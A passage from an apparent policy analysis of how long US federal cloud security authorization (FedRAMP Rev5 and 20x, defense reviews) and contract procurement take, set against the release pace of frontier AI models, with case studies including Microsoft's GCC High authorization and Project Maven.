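GSA later said that authorizations were taking "over a year on average" when the White House issued new FedRAMP policy in July 2024. It did not say which step it counted from or how many cases it averaged. The figure probably covers only the final review, because FedRAMP also gives "over a year" for that stage and two to three years for the whole process. GSA compared the figure with a 2025 average of about five weeks under FedRAMP 20x, which should therefore not be read as the time from a vendor's first preparations to authorization.

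Any such average may leave out some of the longest waits. The JAB had already selected a group of vendors when its authorization path closed. In September 2024, the House Oversight Committee (2024) complained to GSA that these companies had waited nearly a year for clear guidance. FedRAMP had just told at least one of them that it would need an agency sponsor after all. The average would exclude any company that gave up, and it might include only the second attempt of any that found a sponsor and started again.

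### Testing the figure of 12 to 18 months

One source for the common claim that FedRAMP authorization took 12 to 18 months is the Business Software Alliance, a software trade group that FedRAMP quotes in its account of fiscal 2025. The group wrote in December 2023 that a new product review "often takes" that long. In that passage, it gives no sample or start date and does not mention failed applications. It was also arguing for reform, so it had a reason to stress the slow cases.

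Other estimates differ widely. GSA's *FedRAMP ATO Process*, an undated guide, gives 8 to 12 months for "all FedRAMP related activities" without saying which activity comes first. Lazarus Alliance's *How Long Does a FedRAMP Assessment Take?* gives 6 to 18 months from readiness to authorization, and warns that people often confuse this with the time for the assessment alone. Both ranges describe typical or common times, which suggests they leave out applicants who never finished.

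Nobody seems to have checked the estimate of 12 to 18 months against a full list of applicants. It may have been about right for a well-prepared vendor in 2023, but by late 2024 it was too low for the whole process, because the final review alone was taking over a year.

The trade group also reported that a significant change request, the approval a vendor needed before making a major change to an authorized service, took 4 to 12 months. This figure may matter more for AI models. FedRAMP agrees that these requests had become a bottleneck for new technology, because a few overworked agency security teams had to approve them. It adds that nearly every service authorized in fiscal 2023 and 2024 was a version built for government, so agencies did not automatically get the features in the commercial product.

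Segreto found that in 2024 Anthropic had a release every 116 days and OpenAI every 103. Suppose an AI developer launched its first service that year, applied for authorization the same day, and waited two to three years. At the 2024 pace, the model in its application would be six to eleven releases old by the end of the wait. If the developer already had an authorized service and could add a model through a change request, users would be only one to four releases behind. Both ranges would roughly double at the pace of 2025 and 2026.

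### Defense systems

Before Defense Department offices use a commercial cloud service, the service generally also needs a provisional authorization from the Defense Information Systems Agency at the impact level that matches the sensitivity of the data. Level 2 covers information cleared for public release and other low-sensitivity data, levels 4 and 5 cover controlled but unclassified information, and level 6 covers information classified up to secret. The office that will use the service must still sign its own ATO.

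GAO's audits of FedRAMP show little about how much time the defense review added. GAO left the Defense Department out of the agencies whose files it examined for *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) because another GAO team was already reviewing the department's cloud work. The White House data on agencies' cloud use in the 2024 audit also exclude the department, since its data are classified. If the defense review began only after FedRAMP had finished, the civilian figures would be a minimum for defense users. Where the two reviews overlapped, the extra wait could have been short.

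The department also relied on FedRAMP's standards for its contractors, which drew it into the programme's most contentious case.

### Microsoft's GCC High

Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of its authorization, based on internal memos, emails, meeting minutes, and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

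The Justice Department authorized GCC High in early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP received the file that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing how data moved between servers and where it was encrypted on the way. Microsoft said that producing them for every service in the package was too challenging, so the reviewers asked it to begin with email. Months later, the company sent a paper on its encryption strategy that did not show where data was encrypted and decrypted. The next three years followed the same pattern of meetings, long silences and incomplete answers.

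In October 2023 Brian Conrad, FedRAMP's interim director, ended the review and told Microsoft it would have to start over. His staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions, but still lacked the diagrams. At a meeting that December, the Justice Department's chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, sided with Microsoft and criticized FedRAMP's work.

A new director, Pete Waterman, restarted the review in 2024 with a different team, which set aside the argument over diagrams and looked at other evidence. The team reviewed only two of the many services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems with how Microsoft scanned for vulnerabilities and how promptly it fixed them. It concluded that it lacked confidence in assessing the system's overall security.

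FedRAMP authorized GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. According to the team's summary, a refusal would have affected the agencies that already used the product, and an authorization with conditions and continued oversight was "better value". In an attached report, FedRAMP listed the deficiencies and warned of unknown risks.

By then GCC High had spread to other agencies and to defense contractors such as Boeing. Agencies had come to depend on it during the long review, which made it harder to refuse authorization.

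The case took about 56 months from April 2020, although the second review accounts for only a few of them. Despite its length, the review was not thorough. The 480 hours equal 12 weeks of work for one full-time reviewer, or about 11 hours a month over the three and a half years to October 2023. The review also did not reveal that Microsoft used engineers based in China to service the system. According to one Justice Department employee, officials there learned of this from ProPublica's reporting in 2025. Microsoft acknowledges that the security plan it gave the department did not mention foreign engineers, but says that it told officials about them before 2020.

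Microsoft maintains that it provided "comprehensive documentation" throughout. John Bergin, its main contact with the government, told ProPublica that something was always missing from the diagrams because FedRAMP had no standard for drawing them. His complaint has some merit, since a request without a clear standard can continue indefinitely. But FedRAMP did give Microsoft a template showing the detail it wanted, and former reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely supplied the same information. A reviewer told the Justice Department at the time that FedRAMP was asking Microsoft only for what it asked of every other provider.

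GCC High was an extreme case, and reporters chose it for that reason. Agency officials told GAO for its 2019 audit that the JAB's reviews took longer than those of single agencies but appeared to be more detailed. GAO also checked ten authorization packages at four agencies and found incomplete plans for fixing weaknesses at all four. Slower reviews may well have been better on average, but the number of days is a poor measure of quality. Hours of reviewer time and the share of a service that reviewers examined would be more informative.

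### Who pays the assessor

FedRAMP's small staff depends heavily on third-party assessors. Vendors hire and pay these firms, so an assessor that reports too many problems may lose its client. ProPublica found some evidence that this affected Microsoft's GCC High. A former FedRAMP reviewer said that in 2020 both of Microsoft's assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately admitted that they could hardly get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos still recommended the product. FedRAMP thought Kratos should push Microsoft harder and placed the firm on a corrective action plan, which can end in the loss of accreditation.

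Kratos "absolutely refutes" that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and says Microsoft submitted every diagram FedRAMP required. Microsoft says it knew of no private complaints. Bergin also argued that FedRAMP accredits the assessors and should either accept their answers or raise its doubts with them. GSA, replying for FedRAMP, denies that the payment arrangement creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It says assessors should record any problem they find as a formal finding so that the vendor can fix it.

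In GAO's 2019 survey, 22 of 23 agencies called third-party assessments beneficial, and officials said the assessors' work reduced the time they needed to authorize a service. These responses concern convenience, and an agency that relies on an assessor's report may have no way of knowing what the assessor left out.

FedRAMP's own practice partly supports the objection. ProPublica reports that the programme encouraged assessors to share confidentially any criticism they were unwilling to put in their official reports, which suggests that it did not trust those reports to be complete. *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) extends the warning to the AI services that agencies are now buying. A faster review of these services that relied more on the assessor would save time at the stage where the vendor's money has the most influence.

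## Before-and-after figures: security authorization since 2025

FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in the fiscal year ending September 2025, up from 49 the year before, and 131 of the 144 came through the older Rev5 route. Officials also began to quote a review time of about five weeks, when a year earlier reviews had been taking more than a year, though the five weeks cover only the last stage of the Rev5 route. Many accounts credit both improvements to FedRAMP 20x, the automated route that GSA announced in March 2025, but it did not open to vendors in general until August 2026.

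### Clearing the old queue

FedRAMP made clearing the backlog its top priority in December 2024, three months before the 20x announcement. According to FedRAMP, it put nearly all its staff on final reviews and dropped most other work. In those reviews, staff had been trying to eliminate all risk. The FedRAMP Board, which oversees the programme, now let them focus on whether agencies had enough information to weigh the risks themselves.

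In its April progress report, FedRAMP (2025) counted 73 authorizations so far that fiscal year, 29 of them in the preceding month. The total rose to 104 in the June report (FedRAMP, 2025) and 118 in the July report (FedRAMP, 2025). Together with the year-end figures, these reports show how many authorizations came through each route.

| Period | Rev5 | 20x | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1, 2024 to March 24, 2025 | 44 | 0 | 44 |
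| To April 24 | 29 | 0 | 73 |
| To June 26 | 31 | 0 | 104 |
| To July 30 | 10 | 4 | 118 |
| To September 30 | 17 | 9 | 144 |

FedRAMP had finished half of the year's authorizations by April 24, but vendors could not submit a 20x package until May 30, so the new process cannot explain the surge. GSA has a better case if "20x" means the whole overhaul of the programme. FedRAMP sometimes used the name that way, including in the titles of monthly reports that covered both routes.

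Also in April, 26 contracted reviewers and four federal employees left after what FedRAMP called a "three month review marathon". Output then fell, but FedRAMP still authorized 58 services through Rev5 over the rest of the fiscal year, or about 11 a month, compared with four a month in fiscal 2024. It also had less left to review, with the queue down to 25 packages in April and fewer than 15 in July.

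Authorizations account for only part of that drop. Nearly 90 services were waiting in October 2024, and another 69 packages arrived by the end of July. Subtracting the 114 Rev5 authorizations leaves about 45, three times the queue FedRAMP reported. Vendors may have withdrawn the other 30 or so, FedRAMP may have sent them back, or the counts may be based on different definitions of the queue.

### What the five weeks cover

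The figure seems to come from the July report, where FedRAMP wrote that its queue of agency authorizations held fewer than 15 services, "with a typical review time of under five weeks". An outside assessor had already tested each service in that queue and an agency had signed its ATO, so the five weeks exclude all earlier steps.

In August, GSA announced that 20x, which had produced four authorizations by then, had cut "the time for authorizations" to about five weeks. Nextgov reported this as GSA's estimate. By February 2026, FedTech's *FedRamp 20x Opens the Door to Fast Access to Secure Services* (2026) had attributed the five weeks to automation and streamlined reviews. Reviews had been streamlined, but the packages behind the five-week figure were Rev5 packages, which FedRAMP staff reviewed under the Board's new instructions.

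FedRAMP's own figures for Rev5 vary a little, from "30 days or less from submission to authorization" in June to under five weeks in July and under 30 days in September. Only the June wording has a clear starting point. The July figure could leave out days when a package sat unopened, but the rest of the report suggests it doesn't leave out many. FedRAMP authorized ten Rev5 services in July. At that rate, a five-week wait from submission would mean about 11 open files, which fits a queue of fewer than 15.

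The whole process shortened by less than the final review did. FedRAMP's old estimate of two to three years included a final review of one to two years, which left about 12 months for everything else. If those earlier steps still take as long, a vendor with a sponsor would now need about 13 months in total. That is roughly half to two-thirds less than before, compared with a cut of at least 90 percent in the final review. The estimate is rough because nobody seems to have timed the earlier steps again.

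The time saved matters most to agencies that wait for FedRAMP's decision before they use a service. The sponsoring agency never had to wait for that decision, so it gains nothing from a faster one. At OpenAI's average pace, a one-year review spans six main releases, while a five-week review takes about half the time between one release and the next.

The 144 services authorized in the record year probably waited much longer, on average, than the five weeks. Many had been in the queue since fiscal 2024 or earlier, and one of them, Microsoft's GCC High, waited 56 months.

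### How FedRAMP 20x works

Under FedRAMP 20x, most vendors don't have to find an agency sponsor. 20x also replaces most of Rev5's written security plan with Key Security Indicators, which summarize the security capabilities a cloud service should have.

For each indicator, the vendor's engineers build a check that runs on the live service. To show that it keeps activity logs or installs security patches, for example, the vendor can supply configuration data instead of a description of its policy. Each check needs a clear definition of failure. FedRAMP aims to automate more than 80 percent of the requirements, with people explaining and judging the rest.

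An independent assessor then examines whether the checks prove what the vendor claims, sometimes by reading the code behind them. The vendor puts the results in a trust center, an online repository of security evidence that FedRAMP and agencies can open. Much of the evidence is machine-readable, so their software can process it. FedRAMP reviews the package and makes its decision. The checks keep running afterwards, whereas Rev5 relies on a yearly assessment. A vendor that fails to meet the continuing requirements loses its certification.

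Automation makes the evidence quicker to produce and read, but someone still has to decide whether a check is adequate. In its recap of the second pilot, FedRAMP said several things had significantly sped up its reviews, including prompt access to the trust center, consistent file formats, short explanations of what each piece of evidence was for, and an assessor who had already reviewed the code. Vendors and assessors do nearly all of this work before FedRAMP starts its review.

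### The pilots

The first pilot covered the low level. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, FedRAMP received 26 complete packages between May 30 and August 18, 2025. FedRAMP's *Timeline* lists 12 initial authorizations from those 26 packages. The year-end account lists 13 authorizations from 27 submissions, and the total of 144 is based on that count of 13.

The first four services received authorization by July 30, so none of them can have waited more than 61 days. FedTech cites pilot authorizations in "under two months" as a sign of the new route's speed, and that figure is about right for the quickest cases. But FedRAMP finished only 13 of the 26 reviews by the end of September, when the remaining vendors had been waiting at least 43 days. A government shutdown from October 1 to November 13 then kept FedRAMP from meeting with them. By the time it ended, they had waited at least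 87 days.

FedRAMP attributed the delay to both the shutdown and unexpected demand. It had also invited anyone to apply, with very few rules about format, and the packages it received ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing".

The second pilot, at the moderate level, ran from November 18, 2025, to the end of March 2026 and was much more selective. FedRAMP accepted only vendors that had passed the first pilot, AI services on its priority list, and suppliers of tools that agencies and vendors needed for 20x. It limited the first group to three participants to meet a tight schedule. The first authorizations came on March 6, 108 days after the pilot began, and six more providers had received theirs by April 27.

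There were 14 submissions in all. By November 2026, about 14 services had pilot certifications at this level (Will, 2026, *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*). If these are the same services that were submitted, none failed. That could reflect careful selection and close help from FedRAMP, or an easy test.

### Priority for AI services

In August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) began to prioritize conversational AI services for routine use by federal workers over other applicants. To qualify, a vendor must keep agency data separate and offer the account controls that large organizations expect. It must also be on GSA's main schedule of contracts and show either demand from at least five large agencies or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers. These conditions favour companies that have already found government customers and a way to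 sell to them.

The vendor must also be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of joining the list. The rule sets no deadline for FedRAMP's own review, although some accounts present the two months as a target for approval.

FedRAMP added ChatGPT Enterprise, the first service on the list, on September 2, 2025. OpenAI planned to complete authorization at the low level by early November. FedRAMP's Marketplace gives the certification date as January 9, 2026, 129 days after ChatGPT joined the list. The shutdown accounts for at most 43 of those days. On April 27, OpenAI (2026) announced that ChatGPT and its service for software developers had reached the moderate level, 237 days after FedRAMP granted priority. OpenAI put out five main releases during that period.

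This is one of the few 20x cases with a public date well before certification. Even so, 237 days is a minimum for the whole process, because OpenAI must have done some of the preparation before September. That minimum is much shorter than the old two to three years, but OpenAI is a large company whose application had priority and extra help from FedRAMP.

### Seventeen months to a first certification

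FedRAMP repeatedly postponed the opening of 20x to ordinary applicants.

| Date of forecast | Expected opening |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | Low level, within two months |
| August 2025 | Low and moderate levels, by January 2026 |
| September 2025 | Low and moderate levels, by the end of March 2026 |
| May 2026 | Low and moderate levels, between July and September 2026 |

The low-level route opened on August 31, 2026, about a year later than the June 2025 forecast. Some of the delay was deliberate, because vendors cared more about the moderate level and FedRAMP (2025) decided to start that pilot before opening the low level to everyone. The shutdown added six weeks. Nextgov/FCW's *Navigating FedRAMP 20x and the continuous compliance imperative* (2026), an opinion piece, attributed slow work on the standards to funding cuts and staff shortages.

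FedRAMP released the final requirements, the Consolidated Rules for 2026, in late June. Applications for Class A opened on August 3. FedRAMP says the first Class A certification came "over 17 months" after the 20x announcement, so it came in late August at the earliest.

Class A requires much less than the old authorizations did. According to FedRAMP (2026), a vendor can apply with a SOC 2 Type II audit report, which it may already have for its commercial customers. In this audit, an accounting firm tests the vendor's controls over several months. Once a federal customer uses the service, the vendor has 12 months to begin moving to Class B or higher.

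Class C, the most common class on the Marketplace, is a fairer comparison. FedRAMP announced the first full certification in that class, for the AI search company Perplexity, on November 2, 2026. That was 588 days after the 20x announcement, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put out 24 main releases in that time.

The Class C pipeline opened on August 31, so Perplexity's application took at most 63 days. That is fast, but Perplexity was by definition the quickest because it finished first, and later applicants may face a longer queue.

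In early November, Will found seven Class A certifications and one Class C certification, held by Perplexity. No service had earned a full certification in Class B or D. Another 12 services, including Google's Gemini for Government, had Class B pilot certifications. Counting the pilots, 20x had produced about 34 certifications, while Rev5 had produced 131 in fiscal 2025 alone.

Nearly 100 products had started the process, including one from Anthropic. FedRAMP had received nearly 30 listing requests by the end of July, so interest has grown quickly. But these products are in "initial implementation", meaning the vendor is still setting up its service to meet the rules. Their number indicates how much work is coming but is little help in estimating how long that work will take.

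FedRAMP plans to pilot Class D in late 2026 and open it in early 2027. That timing matters for AI vendors whose customers need the old high level, because Rev5 closes to new applicants in June 2027.

### Defense reforms

The Defense Department has three reforms of its own. It set out one of them, the continuous authorization to operate, in a February 2022 memorandum. Officials approve a software team's methods and monitoring, and the team can then release updates without a new authorization each time. The team must constantly monitor its security controls, actively defend its systems, and use a secure process for building software. The first approval still takes time, so any time saved comes with later updates.

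Software Fast Track dates from spring 2025. The department's acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, ordered a plan within 90 days for approving commercial software faster. The plan was meant to replace much of the paperwork with outside assessments, lists of each product's components and automated review. The 90-day deadline applied to the plan, not to the approval of products.

In September 2025 the department announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its risk management framework. The construct has five phases, from design to operations, and relies on automation, continuous monitoring and the reuse of earlier assessments.

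These launches came with methods and goals but no measured times from before and after. A useful measurement would track comparable systems from the first request to the first day of use, and separately record how long each later update took. Without such a measurement, we cannot say how many days, if any, the defense reforms have saved.

### Who applied, and for what

Average review time can fall because the applicants have changed or because reviewing has improved. In the first 20x pilot, the largest category of submissions came from companies that sell software for automating security evidence, and some could use the pilot to demonstrate their products. The second pilot took only selected vendors. Neither group resembles the applicants in the old queue, which included sprawling products such as GCC High.

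FedRAMP has also changed what an assessment covers. Its new rule on scope limits assessments to the parts of a service that can directly affect customers' information. That may be sensible, since the old guidance on boundaries had confused people for years, but it also leaves less to review. The certified product can also be more limited than the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* says the government version initially lacks some features of the commercial platforms. An agency could therefore get a certified service sooner and still wait for the feature it wanted.

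Vendors do more of the work than before. FedRAMP concluded from its first pilot that vendors need to involve their engineers heavily. Under the 2026 rules, even existing Rev5 vendors must replace Word and Excel files with structured data, and FedRAMP expects them to buy or build the tools to do it. A company with modern, automated systems may find this easier than writing hundreds of pages, and FedRAMP reports that participants liked avoiding the rush of paperwork before an audit. An older company might need many months of engineering before it can apply, and the published review times would not show that difference.

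Budget and staff cuts make the improvement in 2025 harder to interpret. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA launches second phase of FedRAMP 20x backed by OMB* (2025) reported that FedRAMP's budget had fallen from $22 million to $11 million during the fiscal year. About 50 people had left, and FedRAMP had 28 employees in September, up from 20 in July. It still completed nearly three times as many authorizations, which could mean that the old process wasted a great deal of effort or that each service got less attention.

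It is also hard to tell how many agencies use the services that come through 20x. The opinion piece in Nextgov/FCW predicted that agencies would avoid them until standard guidance existed. FedRAMP says pilot services "have already seen wide-scale usage across government", but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this on the Marketplace. In July 2026, it stopped publishing figures on agencies' reuse of authorizations, according to its change log. ChatGPT's Marketplace entry shows a single agency authorization, which may well be an undercount.

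### Security concerns

People who have worked for FedRAMP told ProPublica that the programme is now little more than a rubber stamp for industry. They pointed to its small staff and record number of authorizations. GSA replied that FedRAMP has stronger oversight than it did when GCC High arrived in 2020. It also said that FedRAMP's role is to give agencies the information to decide for themselves whether a service is secure enough, not to make that decision for them.

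Eric Mill, a former GSA official who co-wrote the White House's 2024 policy on FedRAMP, rejects that description. The policy called for an expert programme able to "analyze and validate" vendors' security claims, and he thinks the public expects the same. FedRAMP can cite the same policy's call to expand the Marketplace rapidly and automate reviews. But checking that a file contains enough information takes less time than checking whether the service is secure, so some of the fall from over a year to five weeks reflects the smaller task.

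FedRAMP has loosened several rules. It no longer assumes that all federal data in a service is sensitive enough to need government-approved encryption. It has also replaced the formal plans in which vendors promised to fix known weaknesses with a list of weaknesses that the vendor has accepted. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) notes that vendors no longer have to report incidents in which a loss of confidentiality was merely possible.

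FedRAMP argues that the old rules often produced paperwork instead of security. It says vendors already used the repair plans mostly to tolerate weaknesses for a long time, so the new list is a more honest record. Other rules have become stricter, requiring vendors to look for weaknesses more often and more thoroughly than under the old monthly scans, and to fix the dangerous ones faster. Agencies are also better informed when they can see this month's results instead of last year's audit.

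This argument is good for things a script can check, such as settings, patches and logs, but weaker for problems nobody thought to test for. Automated checks might have missed Microsoft's use of engineers based in China to service GCC High, just as the written plan did. The assessor is supposed to notice such gaps, but the vendor still pays the assessor, and FedRAMP's recap of the second pilot says assessors were unsure how deep and broad their testing should be.

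Agencies now have more responsibility for the final judgment, but they often lack the staff for a thorough review. Many had been reluctant to pay to sponsor a service, and they may be just as reluctant to pay for a close review of the evidence FedRAMP sends them.

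## Contract records: how long government buying takes

A FedRAMP certification saves an agency from repeating the security tests, but the agency still has to buy the service. The most detailed data on how long purchases take come from the Defense Department. GAO examined about 235,000 defense contracts and orders signed between October 2018 and September 2022 and measured the days from solicitation to award, known as procurement administrative lead time (PALT).

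The median for all awards fell from 41 days to 32, but the largest purchases slowed down.

| Value of award | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $250,000 to under $50 million | 36 | 36 | 31 | 29 |
| $50 million or more | 185 | 223 | 250 | 255 |

*Median PALT in days, by fiscal year.*

OpenAI puts out a main release every 61 days on average. The 2022 median time for smaller awards is about half that, while the median for the largest awards is long enough for four releases.

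### Where the figures come from

GAO took both dates from the central procurement database, starting with the first full year in which officials had to record a solicitation date. It asked the Army, Navy, Air Force and Defense Logistics Agency to check a sample of awards that had apparently taken five years or more. They replied that all or most of the figures were wrong or misleading. In some cases, staff had entered the solicitation date of an old umbrella contract for a new order placed under it.

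Fewer than 2,000 awards had such long times. That is too few to move the overall median much, but unusual records can distort the median of a small group. For example, the Logistics Agency's new contracts worth $250 million or more have a median PALT of 1,707 days. Its officials think this is because the group includes administrative paperwork issued under long-running contracts.

### Why large awards slowed down

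GAO does not give a cause for the slowdown in awards above $50 million, but its breakdown shows that most of it occurred in umbrella contracts, which set general terms for later orders. These made up about 70 percent of the awards in that group, and their median time rose from 185 days to 300. New stand-alone contracts of the same size slowed by only 14 days, and orders by 30.

Agencies awarded nine in ten of the large umbrella contracts competitively, and the median time for those rose from 185 days to 308. For the rest, it fell from 292 days to 235. The slowdown therefore mainly affected large competitions. Officials may have received more bids or bought more complicated things, or the pandemic may have disrupted their work, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

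Four in five awards below $50 million were orders under existing contracts, and the median time for those orders fell from 22 days to 18. The department's headquarters was not regularly monitoring this drop or the rise in times for high-value contracts. When GAO asked about the rise, one official said that because resources were limited, the office focused more on high-value contracts.

An AI subscription is more likely to resemble the department's ordinary IT purchases, which took a median of 25 days, compared with 137 for research and development. The data end two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they don't show how quickly the department buys frontier models. They also cover only defense, but civilian agencies have had to record the same dates since 2021, so a government-wide analysis is possible.

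### What PALT leaves out

For GAO's April 2026 report on AI purchases, senior leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs said that a contract under the federal acquisition regulations can take two years to award. They blamed market research requirements and an approval process that can itself last a year. OpenAI would put out about 12 main releases in that time.

The two-year and 25-day figures can both be accurate. The 25-day figure is a median that includes many simple orders. Like every PALT figure, it excludes earlier work such as defining the need and finding the money. Congress normally provides that money a year at a time, so an office that did not budget for AI may have to wait for the next budget.

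PALT also ends when the contract is signed. A losing bidder can then protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency usually has to suspend work in the meantime. Delivery, installation and training come later still.

The Defense Department's tool for tracking milestones in its largest purchases should show part of the time before solicitation, but staff rarely fill it in. In fiscal 2022 it held records for 110 awards above $250 million, while the procurement database listed 845. About a third of the tool's records lacked basic information such as the actual award date.

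Weapon programmes take much longer. In June 2025, GAO reported that major defense programmes take almost 12 years on average from programme start to deliver their first usable capability. That time includes designing, building and testing ships, aircraft and missiles, so it is a poor guide to how long it takes to buy a chatbot. It is more relevant when AI is part of a weapon, because a model chosen early in the design could be many generations out of date by the time troops receive the weapon.

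### What slows AI purchases

GAO's 2026 report draws on 13 AI acquisitions and interviews with officials at five agencies. GAO selected the acquisitions for variety, so they are not representative. The officials mostly described delays without saying how long they lasted. All five agencies said traditional buying schedules fit poorly with the speed of AI development.

One reason government buying is slow is a shortage of experts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had trouble getting data scientists and security specialists for a system that detects unusual network activity, and it reported delays in its acquisition work. At Veterans Affairs, a team buying software to help assess benefits claims struggled to decide how to compare bidders because it lacked technical expertise.

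Officials also found it hard to specify what they wanted. NIST told GAO that well-defined, universal tests for AI services do not yet exist because the services vary so much. Data rights are another difficulty because a buyer has to settle early who will own the data and who may see the outputs. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not secure certain rights when it bought a tool for assessing storm and flood damage from aerial images, and later could not share the results with state and federal partners.

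A buyer can have to start over because the price is too high. Vendors offered the Army AI targeting for its XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet. The Army rejected the offer and is looking for a cheaper form of licence.

Much of this work happens before the solicitation, so faster awards in the procurement database are weak evidence that agencies are getting AI sooner.

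### Project Maven's 90-day sprints

Project Maven, a defense programme now run by the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, uses machine learning to pick out possible targets in imagery for people to assess. Its officials told GAO that they hold weekly planning meetings and work in 90-day sprints to get new capabilities to users quickly.

The programme aims to deliver improvements every 90 days once vendors are under contract. That period excludes the time needed to choose and hire them, and GAO has no figure for how long Maven's deliveries took before. If a programme built on commercial frontier models also worked in 90-day sprints and chose its model at the start of each one, OpenAI would release one or two newer models before the sprint ended.

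The Defense Department started Maven quickly by funding it without well-defined or documented requirements. Officials then found they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliverables this approach depends on. They are now adding performance measures and requirements before awarding follow-on contracts.

Maven also gave relatively small contracts to several AI vendors and tested their products before committing to larger purchases. Testing several vendors takes time at the start, but an agency that picks the wrong one may have to repeat the whole purchase.

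### Faster ways to buy

Agencies can already avoid parts of the normal process. Only for orders under existing contracts are there measured times to compare.

| Method | What the buyer can skip | Evidence of time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Order under an existing contract | A new open competition and most negotiation of terms | Median 17 to 69 days shorter in three military departments, for awards under $10 million |
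| OneGov | Separate price negotiations with the vendor | Promised, with no published times |
| USAi | A separate purchase from each chatbot vendor | Promised, with no published times |
| Agreement outside the acquisition regulations | Many standard contracting rules | Promised, with no published comparison |
| Defense software pathway | The standard approval process for military requirements | A one-year deadline |

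**Existing contracts.** Any agency can order from the GSA schedule, a catalogue of approved vendors and prices. Across the Defense Department, orders under existing contracts had a median procurement administrative lead time (PALT) of 21 days, compared with 97 days for new stand-alone contracts.

That comparison overstates how much time orders save. The Defense Logistics Agency placed almost a third of the orders, many by computer, and nearly 90 percent of its orders had the same date for solicitation and award. The advantage was smaller in the military services. For awards under $10 million, orders were 17 days faster than new contracts in the Army, 53 in the Air Force and 69 in the Navy. Even these figures may overstate the time saved, because agencies probably use orders for simpler purchases.

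Another office had to set up the existing contract first, and the median time to award a defense umbrella contract was 179 days. An agency avoids that wait only if a suitable contract is already in place.

Existing contracts can be restrictive too. FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities draft plans for reducing disaster damage, and officials concluded that a new contract would make them miss key deadlines. They used an existing contract instead, but its terms did not let them require the vendor to test improvements after the award.

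Agencies across the government slowed new awards in fiscal 2025 and spent more through existing contracts, after the White House told them to consolidate purchases at GSA, according to Bloomberg Government's *IT Buying Consolidation Slows Use of Governmentwide Contracts* (2026). If orders under existing contracts remain faster than new contracts, this shift will lower the median PALT even if neither kind of purchase speeds up.

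GSA launched OneGov in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. By August it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An agency that uses one of these agreements can skip its own price negotiations, but it still has to find the money, place an order and sign an ATO.

GSA says OneGov streamlines buying, but the published results concern price. *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, October 2026) reports a 40 percent discount on usage of Claude models, with no minimum purchase. The lack of a minimum could also save time, since an office can start with a small order instead of planning a large one. But orders below $250,000 generally don't need a solicitation date in the procurement database, so PALT data would miss many of these purchases.

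GSA's USAi platform gives agencies chatbots from several developers in one place, along with the cloud infrastructure to run them. GSA tests the models repeatedly, partly to judge whether new versions are worth their often much higher prices. It is seeking usage-based pricing because it expects most employees to use the service only lightly.

An agency on USAi does not have to buy from each developer separately, but it depends on GSA to add new models. The relevant lag is therefore the time between a model's public release and when GSA adds it to the platform. GSA describes access as quick but does not give a number of days.

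**Agreements outside the acquisition regulations.** Congress lets the Defense Department and some other agencies use "other transaction" agreements for research, prototypes and some later production. The federal acquisition regulations generally do not apply to these agreements, so a company can avoid requirements such as setting up a special accounting system for government work. In July 2025, the Defense Department signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

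GAO says this flexibility may help with vendors' concerns, including slow awards, but it does not compare how long the agreements take with how long ordinary contracts take. It has also warned that the agreements can reduce accountability and transparency. White House guidance says agencies may need more transparency when AI supports decisions that seriously affect people's rights or safety.

**The defense software pathway.** Since 2020, the Defense Department has had separate rules for software programmes. Programmes under these rules skip the standard approval process for military requirements, but they must show that their software works for real users within a year of first committing money to development. An agency usually commits the money when it signs a contract, so the year starts roughly when PALT ends. Measuring how often programmes meet this deadline would require their actual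 delivery dates.

GAO concluded that it was too soon to say which approaches to buying AI work best. None of the four agencies whose policies it checked required staff to record lessons from AI purchases, although such records could help answer the question. In 2023, Veterans Affairs retired an AI tool for suicide prevention because the tool added too little for its cost. The department did not document what it had learned, even though it was buying other AI for the same purpose.

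### Buying a service or a fixed model

An agency can buy a particular version of a model, or a service in which the vendor replaces the model as new ones come out. Most of the contracts GAO reviewed were for services. Officials running some of the most sophisticated systems said the quality of the vendor's service affected results more than the quality of the algorithms did.

Suppose an agency publishes a solicitation for OpenAI's newest model. The award takes 97 days, the defense median for a new stand-alone contract, and staff then use the model for a year. Midway through that year, 279.5 days have passed since the solicitation (97 plus half of 365). With a release every 61 days, staff are on average 4.6 releases behind over the year and 7.6 behind on its last day.

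If the agency instead buys a service whose vendor adds each new model 30 days after public release, staff are on average half a release behind once the contract starts. An agency that expects to use AI for several years may therefore gain more from including updates in the contract than from awarding it a few weeks sooner.

An updated model may answer differently, cost more or handle a particular task worse than the old one, so the agency has to keep testing. GAO found that accepting capabilities as vendors introduce them gets upgrades to users faster but, if the contract has no terms for AI, raises the risk of unexpected costs and declining reliability.

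An agency that buys a service can still choose the wrong company. One senior GSA official compared today's AI vendors to the search engines of the early 2000s and warned agencies not to commit to the next AltaVista. Short contracts reduce that risk but make the agency buy more often, which is tolerable if an order takes three weeks but much less so if a contract takes two years.

### GSA's contract clause for AI

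Since October 19, 2026, GSA has required a standard clause in new contracts for services built on large language models. The clause covers government data and some changes to the model, so it affects how updates reach agencies.

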